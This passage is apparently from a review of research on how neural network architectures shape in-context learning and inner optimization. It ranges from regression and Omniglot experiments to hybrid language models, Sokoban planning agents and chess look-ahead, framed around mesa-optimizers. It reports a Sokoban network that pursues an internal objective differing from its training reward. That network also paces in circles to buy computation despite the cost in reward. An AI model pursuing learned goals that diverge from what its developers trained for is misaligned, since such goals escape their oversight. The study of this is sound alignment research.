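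The ranking also depends on sequence length. When Lee and colleagues gave the best networks 127 examples, four times as many as in training, Llama 2's regression error rose from 0.01 to 18.7 and Mamba's from 0.03 to 26.7, while the GRU's fell to 1.6. A real regression solver would not get worse with more data, so what Llama 2 and Mamba had learned worked only at lengths like those in training. Position encoding, the signal that gives a transformer the order of its tokens, was part of the problem. A transformer without position encoding had an error of 3.1 at the same length, though it too failed at around a thousand examples.

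### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

The test of propensity uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Chan, Santoro and colleagues designed the test in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), and Lee and colleagues adopted it. Each sequence shows eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network must predict. A character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorise every character's label.

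Some training sequences are "bursty", meaning that items occur in clusters, as names do in a text. In a bursty sequence, the character the network must label has already appeared three times with its label, so the network can copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. A second character also appears three times, so that choosing the most frequent label doesn't work. The other sequences consist of characters drawn at random, and the context almost never contains the answer.

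After training, the network is tested on two characters that were not in its training data, labelled 0 and 1 at random. It can get the correct label only from the context, and guessing would be right half the time.

Lee and colleagues varied the share of bursty sequences and trained 1,512 networks:

- **No bursty sequences.** No architecture learned in context, since the examples were almost useless in training.
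- **Half bursty.** Only Llama 2 and Hyena showed a strong tendency to learn in context.
- **90% bursty.** GPT-2, Mamba, H3 and RWKV now did so consistently too.
- **All bursty.** The three recurrent networks, the two convolutional networks, S4 and RetNet still mostly memorised. Llama 2 reached an average accuracy of 0.94 and GPT-2 0.89.

RetNet provides the clearest separation of capability from propensity. It came second on regression, where it had to learn in context, but on Omniglot it did so in only 2 of 108 runs. (By the arithmetic of the experiment, those runs cover all four shares, including the one where nothing could succeed.)

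Speed may explain much of this. The successful architectures began to learn in context within 10,000 training steps, while RetNet and the recurrent networks needed more than 30,000 in the few runs where they did so. By then a network may have memorised most of the labels, which leaves little error for in-context learning to remove. Every network received its images through the same kind of trainable encoder, which could learn to recognise the characters by itself. Memorising was therefore easy for every architecture, and the rest of the network determined how soon in-context learning appeared.

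In-context learning can also fade during training. With half the sequences bursty, Llama 2's average accuracy peaked at 0.77 and ended at 0.62, and Hyena's fell from 0.70 to 0.65. Both must have memorised the labels as well, because all runs reached near-perfect accuracy in training and half of the training sequences were impossible without memory. They differed from the other architectures in that they also learned to use the context for a while. Lee and colleagues describe the two as preferring in-context learning at this share of bursty sequences, which is too strong.

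GPT-2 and Llama 2 both use attention, so something else must cause the difference between them at this share. Lee and colleagues suspect position encoding. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, whereas Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding could well help here, because the network has to connect each image with the label right after it and can learn to do this once for all positions. But the cause is still uncertain, because the two designs also have different MLP blocks, with gates only in Llama 2's, and Lee and colleagues swapped the position encoding alone only on the tasks without a memorising option. On those tasks, the swap made almost no difference at familiar lengths.

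In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether language models would follow examples that contradicted their training. They trained models with 33 million weights on simple children's stories, then gave them examples with "happy" and "sad" swapped, such as a girl who plays with her friends and "is sad". Most architectures failed to adopt the swap. Hyena improved steadily on the swapped labels up to five examples of each kind, but its accuracy with normal labels fell as examples were added, and the researchers could not explain why.

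### Why an earlier study found nothing in recurrent networks

Judged by its best run rather than its average, every architecture except LightConv learned in context on Omniglot. Lee and colleagues suspect that LightConv failed because it mixes tokens with the same weights at every step, whereas DynamicConv computes new weights from the current token. The recurrent networks' success seems to contradict the results of Chan and colleagues, who trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on the same task, with 90% of sequences bursty, and never saw either perform above chance.

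The two sets of results contradict each other less than they seem to. At the same 90% share of bursty sequences, Lee and colleagues' best LSTM peaked at 0.67 and was back at chance by the end of training. The plain recurrent network did about the same. The GRU, which Chan and colleagues had not tested, did better, peaking at 0.82 and ending at 0.57. The recurrent networks succeeded more clearly only when all sequences were bursty. After 70,000 steps, the best GRU then scored 0.87, the best LSTM 0.71 and the best plain recurrent network 0.60, compared with 0.96 for Llama 2.

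The two studies also searched for settings differently. Chan and colleagues ran 15 trials for each network at each of two depths, 2 and 12 layers, with learning rates drawn from a range spanning four powers of ten. On average, about four of the 15 would have fallen between 0.0001 and 0.001, the range Lee and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues tried three depths and three random seeds at each of three learning rates, and added wider recurrent networks to match the other architectures in size. With more trials in a better region, Lee and colleagues were more likely to find a rare success, and they attribute the result to luck with the settings. In both studies, the typical recurrent network did not learn in context on this task.

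Chan and colleagues also tested memory separately, by asking for the trained labels of characters that did not appear in the context. Their transformers did as well as the recurrent networks or slightly better. This complicates the idea of a simple preference for memorising, because the recurrent networks were worse at learning in context but no better at memorising.

### What the data has to look like

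In the same study, transformers learned in context only on suitable data. With 90% of sequences bursty, Chan and colleagues increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. In-context learning improved at each stage, while memory got worse. Giving each character several possible labels, only one of which applied within a sequence, had a similar effect, as did using images by different writers instead of one fixed image per character. Both changes make memorising harder. Using varied images also makes the task itself harder, so the researchers had not expected it to help.

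The transformers usually learned either to memorise or to use the context, but language models do both. Chan and colleagues produced both abilities in one network by making some characters much more common than others. When the frequency of the k-th most common character was proportional to 1/k, which is roughly the pattern word frequencies follow in natural languages, the network memorised the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones. With a stronger skew the network did not learn in context, and with no skew it memorised nothing.

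Omniglot is limited as evidence about inner optimization because a network can succeed by finding the matching image and copying its label, without fitting a model. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a similar choice in regression, where the alternative to memorising is much closer to an in-context optimizer. They drew a fixed list of M hidden rules before training and used only those rules during training. The inputs had eight dimensions, and each sequence had up to 16 noisy examples.

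A network that has memorised the list still needs the examples, but only to work out which stored rule applies. The best way to do this is to average the stored rules w₁ to w_M with weights

pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. In the worked example from the first section, suppose the list contains only the rules (2, 0) and (0, 1), and σ² is 1. After the two examples, the weights are 0.97 and 0.03, and the prediction for the query (0, 1) is 0.03. Ridge regression predicts 0.8, and the true answer is 1. More examples would only make the stored-list prediction worse, since it would settle on (2, 0) and predict 0.

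With up to about 64 rules, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues behaved like this average, nearly perfect on the stored rules and poor on new ones. As the number of rules grew, they moved towards ridge regression, which works for any rule. The change had a fairly sharp threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Training on more sequences per rule brought the network closer to the average below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

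The stored-list average always has the lowest possible training loss, yet above the threshold, training kept moving towards the general method, whose loss was slightly higher. That method must therefore be easier for gradient descent to reach in a transformer, which is the kind of fact needed to study propensity.

A smaller transformer, with half the layers and half the width, had a lower threshold of about 2,900 rules. It had an eighth as many weights by the usual formula, and its threshold was also about an eighth as high. Two networks are too few to establish a law, but the pattern fits the idea that a network memorises as long as it has ample capacity. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in training, also lowered the threshold considerably.

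The timing resembles that seen with Omniglot. With up to about 1,000 rules, the small transformer first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it as it came to rely on the stored list. The time to this turning point grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of rules, so four times as many rules roughly doubled it. Researchers who stopped the same training run at different points could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what the architecture tends to learn.

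Raventós and colleagues trained only transformers. Tong and Pehlevan found that MLPs needed somewhat more variety before they switched, but their comparison includes no recurrent networks or state-space models. We still lack evidence on whether those two architectures learn a regression method when memorising a list would also work.

### Whether starting weights can override architecture

All of these networks started from random weights. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked how much architectures would still differ if each started from weights that suited the task. They trained 430 networks of four kinds: MLPs, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. They used a form of meta-learning, in which thousands of practice tasks are used to find starting weights, and a step size for every weight, that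 let a single step of gradient descent solve a new task as well as possible. The experiment measures how far an architecture's tendencies depend on its starting weights. It doesn't measure in-context learning, because the network learns the new task by changing its weights.

On a simple task, learning a logical rule about coloured shapes from ten examples, the differences nearly vanished. From random weights, accuracy after 200 steps ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 across architectures and input formats. From the tuned starting weights, it ranged from 0.94 to 0.95 after one step. On a version of Omniglot with 20 characters to tell apart and five examples of each, large differences remained:

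| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Tuned start, one step | Tuned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.736 | 0.949 | 0.898 |
| Transformer | 0.119 | 0.896 | 0.554 |
| MLP | 0.285 | 0.753 | 0.601 |
| LSTM | 0.083 | 0.260 | 0.107 |

The transformer's accuracy rose from near the guessing rate of 0.05 to almost that of the convolutional network, which has built-in assumptions about images. The LSTM improved but still did badly. The last column shows that the tuned weights did not fully replace those built-in assumptions. When the practice tasks came only from ancient alphabets, the transformer lost more than a third of its accuracy on other alphabets, while the convolutional network lost very little. Every architecture failed a harder test with modular arithmetic, in which the practice tasks used moduli up to 20 and the test tasks used larger ones.

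Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights. That holds for tasks like the practice tasks, but it needs care as a claim about propensity, because their starting weights came from long training on the same family of problems and so already contained much of the solution. The experiment mostly shows that the architectures are capable of similar things. Arda and colleagues' experiment with different starting weights for a transformer and Mamba-2 suggests the same.

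### Small changes to one architecture

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, instead adapted the architecture to the task. They kept the transformer's overall design but replaced its fixed nonlinear functions (the softmax in the attention layers and the activation function in the MLP blocks) with adjustable curves. They first trained the curves on one task, using eight networks in parallel so that the curves would not fit the quirks of a single network. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from random weights, so any improvement came from the architecture.

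The improvements were large on small algorithmic tasks such as addition, copying and finding an item in a list. The adapted transformers learned addition and nested arithmetic in between a third and a half of the usual training time. On some tasks, the adapted version succeeded reliably, while the standard transformer's success depended on the random seed. But few of these gains carried over to other tasks, where many adapted designs did worse than the standard transformer.

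On text and computer code, the adapted designs were only slightly better, but the gains carried over from one dataset to another. Replacing the softmax didn't help, and training that started from an exact softmax barely changed it.

Teney and colleagues did not test in-context learning against memorising, and their networks were tiny by current standards. But their result is a reason not to read too much into any single toy task. If changing the activation function in the MLP blocks can make an unreliable learner reliable, then the difference between two architectures on Omniglot may reflect how well they suit Omniglot more than how well they learn in context in general.

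### How large the effect of architecture is

On the Omniglot test, data and architecture have effects of about the same size. Llama 2 averages 0.94 when all sequences are bursty and falls to chance when none are. LightConv scores at chance even when all sequences are bursty. Tuning matters nearly as much for some designs. The GRU fails on average but reaches 0.87 in its best run. Architecture makes the most difference when the network could either memorise the answers or learn them in context. No architecture learns from the examples when they are useless, and all thirteen do on easy tasks when the examples are the only source of the answer.

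Whether the average run or the best run is the better guide depends on what a developer selects for. The best run might be the better guide if companies carefully tuned their models for in-context learning, but they tune mainly for performance on data like the training data. On Omniglot, the memorising networks and the in-context learners were equally good at that. Lee and colleagues found the successful GRU because they were looking for in-context learning. A developer who compared only training accuracy would have had no reason to choose it over the many GRUs that memorised. The averages are therefore more relevant for a property that nobody is selecting for, and they differ widely between architectures.

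## Do the differences hold in language models?

Softmax attention's advantage at looking things up carries over from toy tasks to language models. It is mostly unknown whether the architectures' different ways of solving regression also carry over, because studies of language models usually measure how well a model predicts or retrieves, not which procedure it runs. In these studies, researchers have found circuits that count or look things up, but none that resembles gradient descent. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about inner optimization.

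### Inferring an artificial language

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task that lies between regression and real text. The task uses randomly generated automata, small machines that each have about 4 to 12 states and emit a symbol with every move between states. The strings that one automaton can produce form an artificial language. A network reads 10 to 20 strings from one language and predicts each next symbol. The test languages do not appear in training, so the network must infer their rules from the context.

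The researchers trained ten architectures on this task, called RegBench, with between 150 and 40,000 training sequences. Transformers did much better than the rest, which included the LSTM, S4, Mamba and several kinds of linear attention. Most of the others did worse than a simple program that counts which symbols have followed which, except when the training set was very large. The architectures differed little on a standard recall task, which all but S4 learned from 5,000 examples. On RegBench, no architecture did well with one layer, and only transformers kept improving as the researchers added more.

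The attention patterns of an eight-layer transformer suggest how it does this. In the second and third layers, each position attends to the previous token and so comes to hold the two symbols before it. In the fifth layer, each position attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. Suppose the text so far ends in "nh", which has occurred three times before, followed twice by "k" and once by "m". A head that attends equally to all three continuations predicts "k" with probability 2/3. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head, since an n-gram is a run of n symbols. It extends the induction head, which matches only one symbol.

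The transformer's predictions fit this account. On a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a program that counts runs of three symbols, 0.31 from those of an algorithm that tries to reconstruct the automaton, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. They were closest, at 0.16, to the predictions of a small network that received only the n-gram frequencies and learned how to combine them.

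Relative frequencies are the best-fitting parameters of an n-gram model, so the transformer seems to fit a small model to its context. But it can get these frequencies by counting, much as a network could solve least squares with the exact formula. Neither method reduces an error step by step, so neither is optimization under a strict definition.

Akyürek and colleagues then built fixed n-gram heads into several networks. They tested RetNet and gated linear attention on the artificial languages. They also tested all three networks in the table on ordinary text, using models with 340 million weights. Lower perplexity is better.

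| Network | Accuracy on artificial languages | With n-gram heads | Perplexity on text | With n-gram heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.800 | 0.940 | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| Gated linear attention | 0.526 | 0.946 | 15.65 | 15.24 |
| Transformer | 0.926 | not reported | 16.96 | 15.82 |

Adding the heads closed the gap on the artificial languages, so the recurrent networks had lacked one specific mechanism rather than a general ability to learn in context. On text, the transformer gained the most, although it can form such heads by itself. Training on seven billion tokens had apparently not brought out everything the architecture could do. Without the added heads, gated linear attention was by far the worst of the three on the artificial languages but the best on text.

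### What Mamba could do in 2024

When Mamba appeared, researchers had seen in-context learning mainly in large transformers, and no attention-free model of that size existed. Park et al. (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, therefore trained small networks from scratch on a range of tasks. Mamba matched the transformer on linear regression and on imitating small neural networks. It did worse on decision trees, and it failed when it had to retrieve one of 32 random vectors by its key. In one setting its squared error was 0.15, compared with less than a millionth for the transformer.

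Mamba did better on two tasks. One was regression in which 90% of the examples were copies of the same meaningless pair. The other was sparse parity, where each input consists of ten numbers that are 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them. The positions of those two are fixed within a sequence and must be inferred from the examples. A two-layer Mamba learned this task, while transformers with up to 24 layers still did no better than chance after a million training steps. A version of Mamba with S4's fixed recurrence also succeeded, so the input-dependent recurrence was not the reason for Mamba's success. Park and colleagues suspect that the convolution or the gates were responsible.

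Adding a single layer of the other kind fixed each architecture's weakness. A transformer that began with one Mamba block learned sparse parity almost as efficiently as Mamba. Putting one attention layer in the middle of a Mamba stack cut the retrieval error from 0.15 to 0.00006. The researchers' own hybrid, MambaFormer, alternates attention and Mamba layers and handled both tasks. They also tested it on RegBench, and the table shows its percentage of valid predictions after shorter and longer training.

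| Network | 15 passes through the data | 120 passes |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 51.0 | 73.5 |
| Mamba | 69.4 | 87.8 |
| Transformer | 92.6 | 98.9 |
| MambaFormer | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Mamba therefore did worse partly because it learned slowly. The order was different on another artificial language dataset, where the LSTM scored 96%, Mamba 87%, the transformer 84% and MambaFormer 80%. That dataset uses a fixed set of languages that also appear in training, so a network only has to recognise which one it is reading. The LSTM may be good at recognising a familiar language but poor at learning a new one.

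Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, looked for signs of an iterative procedure. They trained a 24-layer Mamba and a 12-layer transformer of similar size on regression with inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. They read out a prediction after every layer by applying the network's own output stage to that layer's activations and correcting only the scale and offset. A probe this simple has little room to solve the problem itself, as more flexible probes often can.

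In both networks, the error fell by a roughly constant factor per layer, and both beat 24 steps of either gradient descent or GD++. This is the best evidence that a deep state-space model refines its answer in stages, as a transformer does. Grazzi and colleagues did not compare the networks with Newton's method, so it is unclear whether Mamba's procedure is as fast as the one Fu and colleagues described in transformers. Mamba's procedure is also fragile, since with 160 examples, four times as many as in training, its error fell in the middle layers and then rose again towards the output. On decision trees, both networks' errors stayed high for more than half of their layers, which looks less like steady refinement.

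The same study tested Mamba language models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 27 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, giving five examples of each. The largest did about as well as GPT-J, a transformer with six billion weights, and came close to a LLaMA model with seven billion. It also beat RWKV models of similar size. But the researchers probed only the networks they had trained on functions such as linear regression. Most of the language tasks draw on knowledge from pretraining, so a model could do well by recognising the task. The doubts about whether transformer language models perform gradient descent apply equally to Mamba.

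### A current design

Many recent language models combine both kinds of layer. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes one, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose layers come in groups of four, three with Gated DeltaNet and one with softmax attention. Its main network has 125 billion weights and uses six billion of them for each token.

Late in pretraining, the engineers replace full attention with a sparse version. A small scoring network ranks blocks of earlier tokens, and softmax attention then covers only the highest-ranked blocks and the most recent tokens. With a million tokens of context, this makes attention 7.6 times faster when the model processes a prompt and 4.9 times faster when it generates text.

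Replacing most of the full-attention layers with recurrent ones improved benchmark scores as well as saving computation. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a smaller model on 480 billion tokens and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. The version with full attention in every layer scored 49.9. The version that limited three of every four attention layers to the last 128 tokens scored 51.2, and the version that used Gated DeltaNet in those layers scored 53.8. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, so they do not isolate in-context learning. The team also cautions that the comparison does not show which component caused the improvement.

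This design is more relevant to inner optimization than its benchmark scores are. Three quarters of the layers that mix information across tokens use Gated DeltaNet, which follows the delta rule, so engineers have built small regression solvers into those layers. The Qwen Team's evaluation covers accuracy, compute and stability, but not what these solvers fit.

### Which layers retrieve

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) determined how a hybrid's two kinds of layer work together to look something up. They studied Qwen3.5, which has the same three-to-one pattern, and Granite 4.0, which combines many Mamba-2 layers with four softmax layers. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the value that belonged to one of the keys.

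In the 32-layer version of Qwen3.5, retrieval first appears at the twentieth layer, which uses softmax attention. The model could still often pick the right value when the researchers removed every layer after that one, but it could only guess when they removed the twentieth layer as well.

The three Gated DeltaNet layers just before the attention layer determine what it looks up. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same list but different questions and copied these layers' output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the layers' recurrent state had the same effect, while copying the output of any other recurrent block had none. Further tests showed that the three layers mainly affect the attention layer's query and hardly affect the keys it searches.

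Removing the three layers would have been a misleading test on its own. It cut attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the value. The same removal reduced accuracy to 13% in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has less of this redundancy. In the larger 27-billion-weight model, several blocks each guide different attention layers, and no single block controls the lookup.

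The researchers also moved the recurrent layers from one model family to the other, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. Without its own query-building layers, the seven-billion-parameter Granite model retrieved nothing, but with Qwen's layers in their place it answered 94% of the questions. The reverse exchange worked much less well. Still, training gave the two kinds of layer a similar role, even though Gated DeltaNet's update rule corrects errors and Mamba-2's does not. For this task, the update rule seems to matter less than the layer's place in the network.

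These experiments change an intermediate result and check how later layers respond, which most regression studies don't do. They reveal a lookup, in which the model has nothing to fit. The same method could test for an in-context optimizer if the prompts contained examples of a numerical rule. If copying the recurrent state from one prompt to another made the model apply the first prompt's rule to new inputs, that state would have to contain something like a fitted model.

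### Which words benefit

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examines where the advantage of hybrids arises in ordinary text. It compares Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, which each have seven billion weights. Their training data and methods were closely matched, but the hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet in most of its layers. Li and Merrill computed how much probability each model gave to the actual next token at every position in a large collection of texts.

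The hybrid predicted most kinds of word slightly better than the transformer did. On average, it gave about 4% more probability to the correct content word, such as a noun or verb, and about 2% more to the correct function word, such as "the". Its advantage was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones, and almost disappeared when the next token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person or object had which attribute, while the transformer was better at closing a bracket that had been open for up to 1,024 tokens.

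A comparison of smaller models also included a purely recurrent network, made of Gated DeltaNet layers without attention. Its average loss ended up close to the transformer's, but it was clearly worse at completing repeated runs of five tokens and better at predicting content words that did not complete a repetition. One would expect a network without n-gram heads to do worse on repeated runs, though repetition in the text is only indirect evidence of copying inside the network. This weakness also fits the results for MesaNet, which matched a transformer in average perplexity but did worse on recall.

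Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of the situation a text describes, for example who currently has a book. They present this as a hypothesis, since they measured which words the layers help the model predict but not what the layers compute.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Tests of individual layer types only partly support that hypothesis. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 architectures with up to about 200,000 weights on 16 small tasks. Softmax attention was best at recall, and some delta-rule layers came close. Most simpler recurrent layers, a group that includes Mamba, struggled with both recall and copying. Almost every architecture could memorise a fixed table of 10,000 keys, so memorisation hardly separated them, as Chan and colleagues also found with handwritten characters.

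The order reversed on two tasks that require updating a state at every step. In one, the network keeps a running sum and reports the last digit. In the other, it tracks the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. The LSTM and the GRU did much better than the rest, while softmax attention and the delta-rule layers scored near zero. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a sequence counted as correct only if every answer in it was right. A network that searched through sequences of moves would need state tracking to work out where each sequence leads, although state tracking is not itself optimization.

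Gated DeltaNet's update formula shows one reason for the failure. For a key of length one, each update multiplies what the layer has stored under that key by α(1 − β), where α is the forgetting factor and β is the size of the correction. Both normally lie between 0 and 1, so the layer can weaken or erase a stored number but cannot reverse its sign. The simplest way to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones would be to reverse a sign at every 1. If β can go up to 2, α(1 − β) can be negative. Li and Merrill point out that DeltaNet variants that allow this can represent much harder forms of state tracking.

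In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) proves that some problems require both kinds of layer. In one such problem, the model reads a string of bits and then a position, and must return the bit at that position, flipped if the string contains an odd number of ones. For 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and there are three ones, so the answer is 1. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can do this in a single forward pass if each bit appears twice in the input, which gets around the restriction on signs.

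At fixed numerical precision, a pure attention model of fixed depth has to write out a number of intermediate steps that grows as a power of the string's length. A pure Gated DeltaNet model needs a state large enough to hold nearly the whole string, because it reads the bits before it can determine which one it needs. Steifer sets the hybrid's weights by hand, so the theorem covers only what the models can compute, not what they learn in training.

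## Do the results extend to search and planning?

A network that plans has to predict the results of different actions and choose one. Planning is much closer than regression to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by optimization, but none of the regression experiments tests it. The best evidence comes from networks that play board games. Researchers have found plans inside both recurrent and non-recurrent networks of this kind, so planning does not require recurrence, though recurrence seems to make it easier to learn.

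### The argument from loops

Most search algorithms repeat one simple step many times. A program that looks for a route through a maze might mark the squares next to the exit, then the squares next to those, and so on until it reaches the start. The program stores this rule once, however long the route is. A recurrent network can do the same, because it applies the same weights at every step and feeds the result back in. In a plain MLP, each weight acts only once per forward pass, so a ten-step search needs ten copies of the rule.

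Some alignment researchers therefore expect recurrent networks to learn optimization more readily. They argue that recurrence helps with training as well as storage. Gradient descent adjusts each weight without accounting for how the others are changing, so a network without loops has to learn every copy of the optimization step separately. In a recurrent network, one improvement to the shared weights improves every repetition. Transformers are in between. Each layer applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, and never feeds its output back into itself. Steps that depend on one another must therefore be in different layers, with different weights.

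Deep transformers trained on regression learned repeated steps, some resembling those of Newton's method, even though their layers share no weights. The lack of shared weights is thus a smaller obstacle than it sounds. But regression may be an unusually easy case, because every step is useful by itself, whereas a search that stops halfway may be of no use. The argument that loops help networks learn inner optimization is therefore more plausible for search than for regression, and a fair test needs tasks that reward planning.

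### Learning to play Sokoban

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks could learn to plan in this game from rewards alone, without a model of the game or a search algorithm. They trained the networks on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes.

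Their best network, called DRC, consists of convolutional LSTMs. A convolutional LSTM keeps a small memory for every square of the board and updates it from the memories of neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. DRC(D, N) has D layers and runs through all of them N times before each move. It also carries its memory over to the next move. DRC(3,3) performs nine layers of computation per move with only three sets of weights. The table shows the percentage of unseen levels each network solved.

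| Network | After 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | 21 | 84 |
| Ordinary LSTM, 3 layers run 3 times | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | 12 | 56 |

A ResNet is a deep feedforward network in which each block adds its output to its input. The designs of I2A, ATreeC and VIN each include some of the structure of a planning algorithm.

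These results support only part of the argument from loops. DRC learned much faster than the feedforward networks, but the ordinary LSTM did worse than them, even though it repeats its layers as often as DRC. A loop seems to help only if the repeated step suits the problem. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it, and a convolutional layer also computes each position from its neighbors. VIN, another example, repeats an update that spreads the value of a goal from square to square. On a simple navigation task, it solved 80% of levels after a million training steps, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for a plain convolutional network. But it came last on Sokoban, where the boxes move as well.

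A high success rate does not prove that a network plans. Guez and colleagues also trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they erased at every step, and it still solved about 95% of the ordinary levels. Improvement with extra time is better evidence of planning. To test for it, they made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave them more computation but no new information. On levels of medium difficulty, the success rate of the DRC networks rose by about 5%, while the ordinary LSTM did not improve.

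### Plans inside the Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They trained linear probes on the network's memory at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next enter that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. The memory probes' predictions usually combine into connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one.

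To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They then changed the network's memory so that it represented the long route, and counted a success only if the network solved the level by that route. Changes to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of levels for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

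In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual movement in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, because the network tended not to make pushes that would trap the box. Their probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

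Their results also explain why waiting helps. Six extra waiting steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. When the network needed these steps to solve a level but didn't get them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The network also learned to gain time by itself, often by walking in a circle at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and giving it six waiting steps without a penalty removed about 75% of the early circles.

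It is harder to say whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and picking the best. In 2024 they could not find a value attached to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later reconstructed much of the algorithm from the network's weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number generally means that the player or a box will move in a certain direction from that square. Learned filters extend these paths a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative number appears at its end, and the same filters spread that number back along the path,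 which erases the path. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The researchers found similar filters in four more networks trained from different random weights.

They conclude that goal-directed mesa-optimizers exist. Even under the strict definition, this network is a much stronger case than any regression solver, because it has competing options and something like a score for each. The score also differs slightly from the training objective. The reward penalized every step, but the scores ignore path length. The network favors short routes only because they connect to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. Still, the same number represents both whether a move belongs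 to the plan and how good the move is, so it is debatable whether the network represents its objective explicitly.

### Planning without recurrence

The Sokoban researchers also found plans in feedforward networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet in 2024 and used probes to read its future box movements almost as well as DRC's. The F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, were 84.5% for the ResNet and 86.4% for DRC(3,3), although DRC's score came from harder levels. The ResNet's plan improved through its early and middle layers, and the network computed it afresh for every move. Bush and colleagues examined a 24-block ResNet. Their probes for box movements improved until about the tenth block and those for the player's movements until about the sixteenth, which suggests the network first plans where the boxes should go. They could steer this network too, though they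 describe the results as preliminary.

The most detailed evidence from a transformer concerns chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess program. Leela normally combines this network with an external search, but the researchers used the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. Counting both players' moves, they then looked for signs of the third move, which is the player's next turn after the opponent's reply. They found three:

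- They replaced the activations on the square where the third move would land with activations from a slightly altered board. In the tenth layer, the average effect was like cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered much less.
- One attention head often carries information from that square to the square where the first move lands. Deleting this single connection, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, had an effect like a drop from 50% to 18% or more in over a tenth of the puzzles.
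- A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, the same kind of probe found the move's landing square only 15% of the time.

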